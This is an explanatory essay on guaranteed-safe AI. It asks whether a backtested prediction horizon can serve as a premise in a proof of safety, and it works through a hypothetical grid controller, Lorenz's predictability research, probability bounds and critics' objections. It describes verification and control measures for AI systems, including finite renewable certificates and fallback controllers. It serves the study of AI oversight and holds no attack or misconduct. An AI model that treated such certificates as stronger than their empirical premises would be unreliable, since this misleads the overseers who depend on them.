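# Can a Measured Prediction Horizon Support a Provable Safety Claim?

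## What is a prediction horizon, and why does a safety guarantee need one?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee against harm. A procedure called a verifier provides this guarantee by proving, or bounding, how closely the system keeps to a written safety requirement inside a mathematical model of its surroundings. These models usually predict the near future better than the distant future. A model's *prediction horizon*, written H, is the longest lead time (the time between making a forecast and the moment it is about) at which the model's error stays within a stated tolerance. Meteorologists have worked with such horizons since the 1960s and ecologists for about ten years, and both mostly find them by measurement, using past forecasts and outcomes. Researchers disagree about whether a horizon measured this way can serve as a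 premise in a proof of safety.

### What the guarantee covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. It defines a guaranteed-safe system as one that comes with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. A *safety specification* states which of those effects are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification within the world model. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof. A weaker one may be a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as computation continues. The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too many possibilities.

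In a hypothetical example, an AI controller runs an electricity grid. Its world model forecasts the load (the power customers draw) hour by hour and computes how each of the controller's actions affects the lines and generators. The specification might require the chance of cutting customers off during the next day to stay below some small limit. The verifier works through the loads the model allows and the controller's responses to them, and returns either a proof that the limit holds or no proof.

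Any such result applies to the real grid only as far as the grid behaves in one of the ways that the world model permits. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this but still prefer it to relying on tests. Their example is a car that drives a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. This suggests that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions, but the inference no longer holds if other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them. They think that tests give the least assurance over long periods because the inputs drift, and they advise designers to assume that this drift will happen. With a world model, a regulator can at least read and challenge the assumptions.

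The strength of the guarantee depends on the quality of its parts, which the paper grades. At Level 0 there is no world model, and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, Level 2 is a machine-learned generative model of causal models, and Level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited. At Level 4, the models come with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law. Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing at the bottom, automated searches for failures ("fuzzing") in the middle, and then methods whose coverage becomes complete only in the limit of infinite time. The strong guarantees begin at Level 8, where the user knows how much of the space of cases remains unchecked. Level 9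 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and Level 10 gives such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read.

Neither scale measures lead time. A load model that engineers have audited line by line is Level 3 whether it predicts well for a week or for an hour, and a Level 9 verifier can in principle bound the probability of failure over any specified number of steps. In the grid example, the horizon depends mostly on the load part of the model, because engineers know the physics of currents in a network very well, while the load depends on the weather and on what several million people decide to do. The paper allows rigorous models of the machinery to be combined with weaker models of the social surroundings. The weaker part will normally set the horizon for the whole model.

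### Why the guarantee has an end date

A world model for control typically predicts one step at a time. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, describes such a model as a probability distribution over the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and action. To predict a day ahead, an hourly model has to run 24 times, using each output as the input to the next run, so any error at hour 3 becomes part of the starting point for hour 4.

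A crude recursion shows what can happen. Let each step multiply the inherited error by a factor g and add a fresh error e, starting from no error at all. After n steps the error is

$$E_n = g\,E_{n-1} + e = e\,\frac{g^n - 1}{g - 1} \qquad (g \neq 1).$$

If g is below 1, the effect of earlier errors shrinks and the total error levels off at e/(1 − g). If that level is within the tolerance, the horizon is unlimited. If g equals 1, the error grows in proportion to the number of steps, and if g is above 1, it grows exponentially and soon exceeds any tolerance. Real models are more complicated, but Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent problems, so it would be rash to assume that the error will level off within the tolerance.

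Dalrymple and colleagues give a probabilistic version in a footnote. Suppose that the specification covers n steps, and that there is reason to believe the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far. If a verifier proves that a policy (the controller's rule for choosing actions) meets the specification in the model, then the policy meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 0.001, this guaranteed probability is 97.6% over a day and 84.5% over a week. Over a year it is about 0.016%, which is too low to be a useful guarantee. These figures assume that ε is constant. If the model errs more at longer lead times, ε rises and the guaranteed probability falls faster. The footnote also limits the bound on ε to "the first n steps", so someone has to supply n and evidence for it.

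The proof can also treat the error as a band instead of a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something like this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both interpretably and accurately. The world model specifies a whole set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check the specification against each one. For the grid, the set could be every course of load that stays within 5% of the forecast, perhaps because the operator keeps that much generation in reserve. The proof then holds for any error within 5% and guarantees nothing if the error is larger. A wider band allows a longer H, which is the time for which the real load will stay inside the band, but if the band is too wide, the reserve cannot cover the loads at its edge and no controller passes.

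So the certificate needs an end date, and the 2024 paper provides for one. It proposes deploying a system for a finite time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period is easier to verify. (The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, Dalrymple's affiliation on the paper, also aims for finite-horizon guarantees.) The grid controller could run on a 24-hour certificate that the operator renews every midnight with fresh data. This is in slight tension with the requirement that the world model cover all relevant future effects, since a transformer that overheats today may fail next week. To catch such cases, the specification has to require that the day also end in a safe state.

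### Sensitivity to initial conditions

Part of the limit on prediction comes from the world itself and would remain even with a perfect model. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) studied systems of deterministic equations whose solutions stay within bounds. He showed that solutions which never repeat themselves are ordinarily unstable, so two states that differ imperceptibly may develop into two quite different ones. Because nobody can observe the atmosphere exactly, no method can forecast its sufficiently distant future. The theorem does not show how distant that is. Lorenz wrote that it could conceivably be "a few days or a few centuries", and suggested comparing pairs of model runs from nearly identical starting states. Lorenz (1975) repeated that the theory shows that predictability decays but does not show how fast. The first ideas about the rate came from running simple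 models.

The usual measure of the rate is the *error-doubling time* T, the time in which a small error grows to twice its size. An initial error E₀ that keeps doubling every T days reaches a tolerance τ after

$$H = T \log_2 (\tau / E_0)$$

days. Halving the initial error buys one extra doubling time, and so does the next halving, which suggests that better instruments could push the horizon out for ever. In 1969 Lorenz argued that in a fluid with many scales of motion, such as the atmosphere, they may not. Errors in the small features, from thunderstorms down to dust whirls, double in hours or minutes and then spread to the larger ones, so each further halving buys less time than the last and the gains add up to a finite total. In his simplified model, cloud-sized motions were predictable for about an hour, weather systems for a few days and the largest scales for a few weeks. *The real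 butterfly effect*, a review of this history, separates the 1969 barrier from the milder sensitivity of 1963, and maintains that Lorenz meant the barrier when he spoke of the butterfly.

Estimates of T have mostly fallen as models improved. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, listed earlier estimates of four days from a 28-variable model in 1965, five days from the first large circulation models in 1966, and three days from a nine-level model with moist processes in 1969. His own estimate, from a model in daily operational use, was about 2.4 days. Errors grew too slowly in the cruder models, so a prediction horizon based on them would have been too long.

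Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that chaos makes an adequate world model impossible. They argue that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate enough models can exist. They add that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. Only the last reply bears on H, and it requires knowing how unreliable the model is at each lead time.

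### Measuring the horizon on past data

The direct way to find out is a *backtest*, in which the model forecasts past periods and the tester compares the forecasts with what happened. Ecologists have recently started backtesting their models. Methods Blog's *Predictability or pondering prediction* (2025) explains that managers increasingly rely on forecasts from models that become less certain the further they predict, so they need to know whether the forecasts are still useful at the range of their decisions. The procedure has four steps.

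1. Hold out some past periods, so that nobody uses them to fit the model.
2. At the start of each period, run the model forward on the information available at that moment, and record its error at every lead time.
3. Average the errors over all periods, separately for each lead time, and plot the result as a curve.
4. Choose a tolerance and read off the lead time at which the curve first crosses it.

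In symbols, let f_i(h) be the forecast for period i at lead time h, let y_i(h) be the outcome, and let there be N periods. With the root-mean-square error as the average, the curve and the horizon are

$$e(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_i(h) - y_i(h)\bigr)^2}, \qquad H = \max\{h : e(h') \le \tau \text{ for all } h' \le h\}.$$

The 1982 paper contains a curve of this kind. Lorenz compared 100 days of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasts, made one to ten days ahead, with the centre's maps of the actual atmosphere on the days being forecast. He measured the error in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, a standard summary of large-scale weather, and averaged the squared error over the globe and all 100 days.

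He also reported two weaknesses that any backtest can have. In regions with few observing stations, the maps of the "actual" state were biased towards the model's own earlier forecasts, so they were not a fully independent check on the model. He also corrected the forecasts for errors in their mean and variance, but estimated those corrections from the same 100 days on which he scored them, a problem that held-out data would have prevented. The first weakness is less of a concern for an electricity grid, because meters record the load independently of the forecast.

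### Measuring the horizon from an ensemble

The other method leaves outcomes aside. The forecaster runs the model many times with slightly different starting states or parameters, or runs several different models side by side, and looks at how far the runs (the *members* of the *ensemble*) drift apart. Lorenz (2005), in *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties*, identified uncertainty with the root-mean-square distance of the members from their mean, and this is a common way to define *ensemble spread*. For M members x₁(h), …, x_M(h) with mean x̄(h), it is

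$$s(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert x_m(h) - \bar{x}(h)\rVert^2}.$$

One then treats s(h) as if it were the error curve and reads off the crossing as before.

The ensemble spread has the advantage of describing tonight's forecast, whereas a backtest gives an average over hundreds of past ones. The two can differ greatly. According to Lorenz, the growth rate in the earliest error-growth study depended heavily on the weather situation, and the four-day doubling time was only a long-run average. An ensemble can in principle distinguish a predictable week from an unpredictable one. But the spread measures how far the members are from each other, not how far they are from the truth. Using it to estimate error is justified only if spread has matched error in the past at the lead times in question, and even a good past record may not be enough.

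Lorenz's 100 days allow a comparison of the two methods on the same data. Yesterday's two-day forecast and today's one-day forecast are both for tomorrow, and they amount to two runs of one model from slightly different starting states. Pairing forecasts this way let him measure, without new model runs, how fast the runs diverge from one another. For errors of a given size, the gap between forecast and reality grew roughly twice as much per day as the gap between runs.

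Actual forecasts gave him a lower bound on how predictable the atmosphere is. The divergence of the runs gave an upper bound, assuming that the real atmosphere diverges at the model's rate. He saw the gap between the bounds as room for improvement, enough to make ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. A safety guarantee that relied on the longer horizon could fail, because that horizon describes what a better model might achieve, and the controller has to run on the model that exists.

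### The grid example in numbers

Suppose the grid operator starts a forecast every midnight for two years, giving 730 day-long windows. The operator runs each forecast for 48 hours to see what happens after the first day. The figures below are invented. Error and spread are root-mean-square averages over all the forecasts, as a percentage of load.

| Lead time (hours) | Backtest error (%) | Ensemble spread (%) | Spread ÷ error |
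|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 0.63 |
| 48 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 0.49 |

The tolerance is 5% of load. The backtest error is 4.6% at 24 hours and 8.1% at 48, and linear interpolation puts the crossing at 24 + 24 × (5.0 − 4.6)/(8.1 − 4.6), or about 27 hours. The operator rounds down and certifies the controller for 24 hours. The ensemble spread is still below 5% at 48 hours, so an operator who relied on it alone would report a horizon of more than two days, even though the backtest error is already 8.1% at that range. A check at one hour would not have exposed the problem, because the spread there is 90% of the error, and the gap becomes large only at the longer lead times that determine the horizon.

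The 27-hour figure depends partly on the tolerance the operator chose. At a tolerance of 4%, the same curve gives about 20 hours, which is too short for a 24-hour certificate, and at 6% it gives about 34. The figure also assumes that the error rises in a straight line between 24 and 48 hours, where the table has no measurements. If the error rose steeply just after the first day, it would cross the tolerance earlier than 27 hours.

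The measure of error matters at least as much. In a forecast of total load, an overestimate in one city can cancel an underestimate in another, but the line between the two cities carries the full difference. A horizon for total load could therefore be several times longer than a horizon for the flow on the weakest line, which may be the first to trip. In weather forecasting, changing the measure has changed both the figure for error growth and its apparent cause. Orrell (2002), in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth*, noted that errors in 500-hectopascal height (Lorenz's variable, in the modern unit) can double in a day and a half or less, which looks like the effect of chaos, but that when error is measured in total energy, most of it comes from faults in the model.

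Some forecasters do not use a fixed tolerance. *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, a study of the European Centre's monthly forecasts, puts the limit at the lead time where the ensemble stops being more skilful than climatology, the range of weather that past records show for the time of year. On the grid, the counterpart to climatology would be the average load for that hour and season. If that average missed by 9%, the model would still beat it at 48 hours, and its "skill horizon" would lie beyond the end of the table. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether a forecast is worth issuing, but it does not help a proof that fails at 5% error. A safety argument that used a published horizon without checking the criterion behind it could be badly wrong.

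The 4.6% error at 24 hours is a root-mean-square average, so it does not mean that the error was below 5% on every day, or even on most days. The average would be the same if the error were 2% on half the days and 6.2% on the other half. The controller has to work on each individual day, and the load has to stay inside the band at every hour of that day, not just the final hour. An operator who used the worst window on record instead of the average would get a shorter horizon, perhaps much shorter, and would then have to ask whether two years were long enough to include a really bad day. Lorenz's 100 days ran from 1 December 1980 to 10 March 1981, a single northern winter. Two years of load data cover every season twice, but they may include no severe cold spell and no year in which a million households buy electric cars.

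A proof of the controller's safety needs a premise such as "for the next 24 hours the load will stay within 5% of the forecast". The operator has only a record of the average error over two past years and a tolerance that somebody picked. The record is also a test result, and Dalrymple and colleagues base their case for guaranteed-safe AI on the claim that test results do not give enough assurance, since the conditions of use may differ from the conditions of the test. In the grid example, the world model is tested instead of the AI system, and the proof depends on the result. Can the measured horizon serve as a premise in the proof, or is it only an assumption that the operator must state beside the proof and keep checking?

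## What exactly is proved when the horizon is a premise?

The grid operator's argument for safety has three steps. Let E be the event that the load stays inside the *error envelope*, here the band of 5% around the forecast, at every hour until the horizon H.

1. Proved: if E happens, the probability of harm is at most δ.
2. Measured: E happens, except with probability at most η.
3. Concluded: the probability of harm is at most δ + η.

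"Harm" means any violation of the safety specification, such as cutting customers off. The number δ is the *harm bound*, and η is the *envelope failure probability*. Step 3 follows from the other two by splitting on whether E happens:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid E)\,P(E) + P(\text{harm}\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E) \le \delta + \eta.$$

Step 1 limits P(harm | E) to δ, and step 2 limits P(¬E) to η. The other two factors are probabilities, so neither can exceed 1.

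Setting P(harm | ¬E) to 1 is pessimistic because it counts every day outside the envelope as a day of harm, although a load 5.1% above the forecast may well cut off nobody. If the operator knew that only one in ten such days caused harm, η/10 could replace η. But that fraction would also have to be measured, using only the few days on which the model had failed.

The argument also depends on how broadly the operator defines E. If the load stays within the world model's limits but a circuit breaker jams in a way the model omits, step 1 no longer limits anything. So E must mean that the real grid stays within what the model permits in every respect that matters to the specification. A backtest of load forecasts gives evidence about only one part of this. The rest needs another term in the sum, which may have no backtest to support it. The figures below set that term to zero, which favours the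 operator.

### What a proof checker can check

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do this, so people need to understand only the checker, not the proof. The checker can check step 1 and the inference to step 3, which is a theorem of elementary probability.

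The verifier cannot check step 2 because it takes no record of the real grid as input. In the formal definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give in an appendix, it takes only the policy and the world model, and computes or estimates how far the policy meets the specification in that model.

The operator could move η into the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a model to include its own uncertainty. The model would then contain a branch, with probability 0.4%, say, in which the load leaves the envelope. The verifier would return δ + η as one proved bound, and the checker could check the whole derivation. But the 0.4% would be an axiom of the model, which the checker would accept without proof. The same gap appears across the field of verification from data. Some methods first fit a model to observations and then verify a controller against it. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026)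 write in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the mismatch between such a model and the true system "remains difficult to quantify".

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The checker certifies only validity. Suppose the load runs 9% above the forecast one day and leaves the envelope. Every line of the proof still follows from the lines before it, but any argument that took "the load will stay inside the envelope today" as a premise was unsound that day.

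The verification literature uses "sound" in another sense. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a Level 9 verifier gives a "sound bound", meaning that the true probability of failure is no greater than the bound, but the formal proof of this holds relative to the world model. A verifier that is sound in this sense produces valid arguments, but whether they are sound in the logician's sense depends on the grid.

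### Which term decides the result

Let δ be one in a million and η be 0.4%, or one day in 250. The sum is 0.000001 + 0.004 = 0.004001, or 0.4001%. A proof that lowered δ a thousandfold, to one in a billion, would still give a total of about 0.4%. A much weaker proof, with δ at one in ten thousand, would give 0.41%. Halving η would almost halve the total.

An η of 0.4% is optimistic. The backtest showed a root-mean-square error of 4.6% at 24 hours. If errors of that size followed a normal distribution, the load would be outside the 5% band at that hour on more than a quarter of days. The operator would have to widen the band or shorten the horizon considerably to bring η down to 0.4%, which is still 4,000 times δ.

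The same split appears in the study of rare catastrophes. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, assuming its argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. With the pessimistic value of 1 that step 3 uses for the flawed case, it would be about one in a thousand.

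This problem has come up in real assessments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, below 10⁻⁴⁰. It concludes that the upper bound on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is wrong. Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents often turn out to be wrong. If that is right, the chance of a wrong assessment is not small in practice.

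Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can lower an estimate as easily as raise it when the probability is moderate. When the reported figure is extremely low, though, practically any other value is higher, so doubt raises the overall estimate. They divide the possible flaws into inadequate theory, inadequate models and wrong calculations, and they think an error rate of one in a thousand for a simple calculation is not unreasonable. A machine-checked proof removes most of the calculation errors but does not reduce the errors in theories and models.

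The operator can check η against daily meter records of whether the load left the envelope, whereas the physicists can't test the collider's safety argument 730 times to see how often it fails.

### From one hour to many

In their ninth footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a guarantee of (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps, assuming that the world model is wrong "with probability at most ε per step". That phrase can be read in two ways, and the formula holds under only one of them.

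Let Wᵢ be the event that the model is wrong at step i. Suppose first that ε limits the probability of an error at each step *given that there has been none before*. The probability of no error in n steps is a product of conditional probabilities, each of them at least 1 − ε:

$$P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\neg W_i \mid \neg W_1, \dots, \neg W_{i-1}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The steps do not have to be independent for this.

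Now suppose that ε limits only the overall probability of an error at each step, whatever happened earlier. Then the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the n separate chances, and all that follows is

$$P(\text{no error}) \ge 1 - n\varepsilon.$$

With ε = 0.001 the two guarantees compare as follows.

| Steps (hours) | If ε is conditional on no earlier error: (1 − ε)ⁿ | If ε is an overall rate: 1 − nε |
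|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| 500 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0 |

The lower figure can occur. Suppose that in a 500-hour run, the model has a 0.5 probability of making no error and a 0.5 probability of erring in exactly one hour, which is equally likely to be any of the 500. Each hour then has an overall error probability of 0.5/500 = 0.001, but the chance of a clean run is 0.50, not 0.61. The chance is lower because the probability of an error rises with each clean hour. After 499 hours without an error, the probability of one in the last hour is 0.001/0.501, almost twice ε.

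For a 24-hour certificate the difference is negligible. It matters when the operator renews the certificate every midnight, because each day then counts as a step. If η is 0.4% for each day, given no breach so far, the chance of a year without a breach is at least 0.996³⁶⁵, or about 23%. If 0.4% is only the overall rate for each day, nε is 1.46 and the formula gives no guarantee for the year.

The operator can estimate the overall rate by counting errors by hour over all backtest windows. To estimate the conditional rate, the operator has to drop each window from the count after its first error. For a single day, it is easier to estimate η directly by counting the windows with a breach at any hour, which requires no multiplication.

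A probabilistic model predicts a distribution and not a single outcome, so being "wrong" at a step also needs a definition. Lobel and Parr (2024) provide a usable one in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simulation lemma is a standard result in reinforcement learning that bounds the error in a policy's value when it is estimated with an imperfect model. They assume that in every state, the real and modelled distributions of the next state overlap in at least 1 − ε of their probability (they write ε_T/2 for ε). After t steps, the two distributions still overlap in at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. They compare this with the cruder method of adding up the distances, which guarantees only 1 − tε. With ε = 0.001, the two bounds at 500 steps are again 0.61 and 0.50. In their two-state example, one system stays in a good state forever, while the other leaves it with probability ε at each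 step. The overlap there is exactly (1 − ε)ᵗ, so no proof could improve the bound without further information.

Requiring the bound to hold "in every state" is demanding, because the grid may pass through states that never came up in two years of data. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) draws a related distinction between a one-step guarantee that holds with a given confidence for any one state fixed in advance, and one that holds with that confidence for all states at once. Multiplying one-step bounds along a path requires the second kind, because nobody knows beforehand which states the path will visit.

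The measurement enters the argument where Dalrymple and colleagues write "we have reason to believe" before the bound on ε. They likewise conclude that "we should believe" the policy will meet the specification, so the proof derives one belief from another. Their main definition covers only the world model. The footnote can give a figure for the real world only because of what someone has reason to believe about ε.

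They do not specify what kind of reason is enough or how strong it must be. A physical argument, two years of backtests and an engineer's hunch would all fit the wording. The strength of the reason affects the final figure. If the operator is only 95% confident that ε is at most 0.001, and has no idea what happens otherwise, the figure for 24 hours falls from 97.6% to 0.95 × 0.976, or 92.7%.

### Probability, confidence and belief

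That 95% is a degree of belief. Readers can easily confuse it with a 95% confidence level in statistics, or confuse either one with the probability of harm.

The probability of harm describes the grid, in this case how likely customers are to lose power tomorrow. Statistical confidence describes the method that produced a bound. Suppose the operator has 95% confidence that η is at most 0.4%, which is roughly what 730 windows without a breach would support if the days are alike in the relevant respects. If many operators repeated the two-year measurement under the same conditions, the method would set the bound too low for at most 5% of them. A degree of belief depends on everything a particular person knows. An engineer who hears that an aluminium smelter will join the grid next month should trust the 0.4% bound less, even though the statistician's calculation has not changed.

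*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from software. If a safety system handles 4,602 test demands without failing, there is 99% confidence that its probability of failure on a demand is below one in a thousand. This holds only if the tests resemble real use and the testers notice every failure. An assessor will not be certain of either condition, and that doubt adds to the remaining 1%. Bishop and colleagues think this added doubt is harder to quantify and likely to need expert judgement.

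Work on guarantees from data usually separates the first two quantities and calls such guarantees "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Samari and colleagues explain that "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately correct" to the probability of violation that the guarantee allows. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove that, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the random samples, a system that passes their procedure stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. (Their δ measures doubt about the samples and is unrelated to the harm bound.) The guarantee assumes that the samples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

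So 95% confidence in η does not leave a 5% chance of harm. If the bound of 0.4% is too low, the true η might still be only 0.5%, and the probability of harm would then be at most about 0.5%. A large error is unlikely if the statistical assumptions hold. With independent days and a true η of 1%, a clean record of 730 days would occur about once in 1,500 attempts.

People who want one number are nevertheless tempted to add the 5% in. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out what this costs. Their expert is willing to state only one belief, namely a probability of 1 − x that a system's failure probability is below y. The worst case compatible with that belief puts the failure probability at y when the expert is right and at 1 when the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

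$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

For the grid, x = 0.05 and y = 0.004 give 5.4%. The proved term of one in a million is now about a fifty-thousandth of the total, and even the 0.4% that took two years to measure is a small part of it. The result also depends on the confidence level, which is a convention, even when the grid and the data stay the same. If the operator asks for 99% confidence from the same clean record, the bound on η rises to about 0.63%, but the folded figure drops to 1.6%.

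The formula is correct as a worst case for someone who has no other beliefs, but it makes modest claims very hard to support. Bishop and colleagues describe a shortcut they have seen in practice, where an assessor who is 99% confident that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁵ treats a bound of 10⁻³ as certain. Under the formula, that confidence supports a bound of only about 10⁻², ten times worse than 10⁻³. They call this kind of conservatism "very unforgiving", at least until there is extensive evidence of operation without failure.

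Experts' actual beliefs are less extreme, but their doubts still dominate the average. Bloomfield and colleagues asked twelve specialists to judge a safety system. Three were sceptics who gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 1%, but the average over the group's beliefs was 1%.

The question arose in the early 1990s during the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The reactor's shutdown software had to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, and the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted that figure. Later tests supported it with high confidence, but Bishop and colleagues recall that it was never clear how confident the assessors had been when they accepted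 it. If "sufficiently confident" meant 99%, how should the safety case have accounted for the remaining 1% of doubt?

Bayesian methods give a single figure that is less crude than the worst case. They start from a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible values of η, and update it on the record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) takes a set of priors that fit an assessor's partial beliefs and reports the worst answer among them. That answer is the probability that the software will handle its next demands without failing, which is different from a bound on the failure probability. For the grid, a prior that treats all values of η as equally likely, updated on 730 clean days, gives a 1-in-732 chance of a breach tomorrow, or 0.14%. The same record therefore gives 0.14%, 0.4% or 5.4%, depending on which question the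 operator asks.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) extends the approach to the world model itself. An AI system assigns a probability to each of many theories of how its environment works and updates these probabilities as data come in. The aim is to use them to bound the probability of harm under the true theory, which is unknown. The guarantee therefore depends on degrees of belief and on the premise that the true theory is among the candidates. That premise can be false even though the candidates' probabilities add up to one.

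## Does a measured horizon hide empirical trust inside a formal guarantee?

A certificate for the grid controller could report both a harm bound of one in a million and an envelope failure probability of 0.4%, or it could report only the harm bound and leave the envelope to an annex. The proof and the backtest would be the same in both cases, but a reader of the second certificate would probably think the grid about four thousand times safer than anyone has shown. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI suspect that the approach encourages certificates of the second kind. Proponents reply that the purpose of a world model is to make such assumptions explicit.

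Nearly all of this dispute is about world models in general or about computer programs. Only one participant discusses anything close to a measured horizon, so most of what follows about horizons is inferred from arguments about models.

### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and later joined Anthropic, made the critics' case in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wants safety researchers to use formal verification as one of their methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. He says that when you combine a world model, a specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to convince him that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the feared outcomes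 and asking why each would or would not happen.

In the grid example, the operator has replaced the question "will this controller keep the lights on for 24 hours?" with "will the load stay within 5% of the forecast for 24 hours?" The second question is easier because the operator can check it against meter readings every day, whether or not the controller is running. One answer also serves every controller the operator might want to certify, as long as the controller does not itself change the load. Joar Skalse, joint first author of the 2024 paper that named guaranteed-safe AI, defends this move in general terms on the forum LessWrong. He argues that the space of possible policies grows in complexity much faster than the environment does, so a model of the environment is easier to learn and check than the policy.

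Skalse's example comes close to a measured horizon. Suppose a chess program must not lose within a set number of moves. Testers could play against it many times and train it to avoid each defeat they found, but they might miss a winning strategy. Developers could instead train a network to model the rules of chess and use ordinary statistics to bound the fraction of positions and moves on which the network is wrong. A verifier could then prove that the program cannot lose within that number of moves under the learned rules. Skalse thinks this guarantee would be much stronger than the one from testing, and its assumptions much easier to audit. He adds that it would "still not be an absolute proof", because the learned rules will probably contain errors that the program might be exploiting.

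The statistical bound plays the same role here as a backtested horizon. Suppose that the learned rules are wrong on one in 10,000 positions sampled from ordinary games, and that the proof covers 40 moves by each side, or 80 positions. If the next game resembles the sample, the chance of meeting an error is at most 80/10,000, or 0.8%. If the next opponent plays strange openings, the sample is a poor guide and the 0.8% bound no longer follows. Hatfield-Dodds's problem now lies in the assumption that the next game resembles the sample. This is a smaller problem than the one the developers started with, but it is still empirical.

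### Proof or estimate

Andrew Dickson objects to the word "proof" as much as to the method. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, quotes his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) at length in her reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Dickson argues that any proof will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed and not fail because of bugs, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that the computer would be free of short circuits and defective transistors. Dickson would find the case for formal models "much more reasonable" if its advocates claimed only rough estimates of failure rates, but he thinks most of them promise proofs that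 the rate is zero.

Ammann calls this a false dichotomy, because proofs of sound bounds lie between certainty and a mere estimate. One could prove, for example, that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 °C while it operates. She is right that a bound above zero can be a theorem, and the grid's harm bound δ is one. But nearly all of the operator's 0.4001% total is η, which is measured. The total can fairly be described as an estimate plus a proved bound of one in a million, which is close to what Dickson says he could accept.

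He also expects any guarantee to hold only over short periods. Ammann answers that short, renewable guarantees can accomplish a lot, and that some designs need very little foresight. In the "black-box simplex" architecture, for example, the verifier shows only that the advanced controller will leave the system in a state from which a simpler, more cautious controller can recover. Predicting two time steps ahead may be enough for that.

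A shorter horizon would make the grid operator's premise more likely to be true. At six hours, the backtest error was 1.8%. If the errors were normally distributed, the load would fall outside the 5% band on about 0.5% of days, compared with more than a quarter of days at 24 hours. But both figures come from the same two years of data, so the evidence for the premise is still empirical.

### Uncertainty inside the model

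The 2024 paper gives three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. Ammann develops one of them furthest, which is to include uncertainty in the model. She uses the idea of a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows everything the real system might do and perhaps some things it never would. For example, a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without specifying the exact temperature. A sound overapproximation can also work without the complete data on the starting state that Dickson thinks a guarantee about the real world would require.

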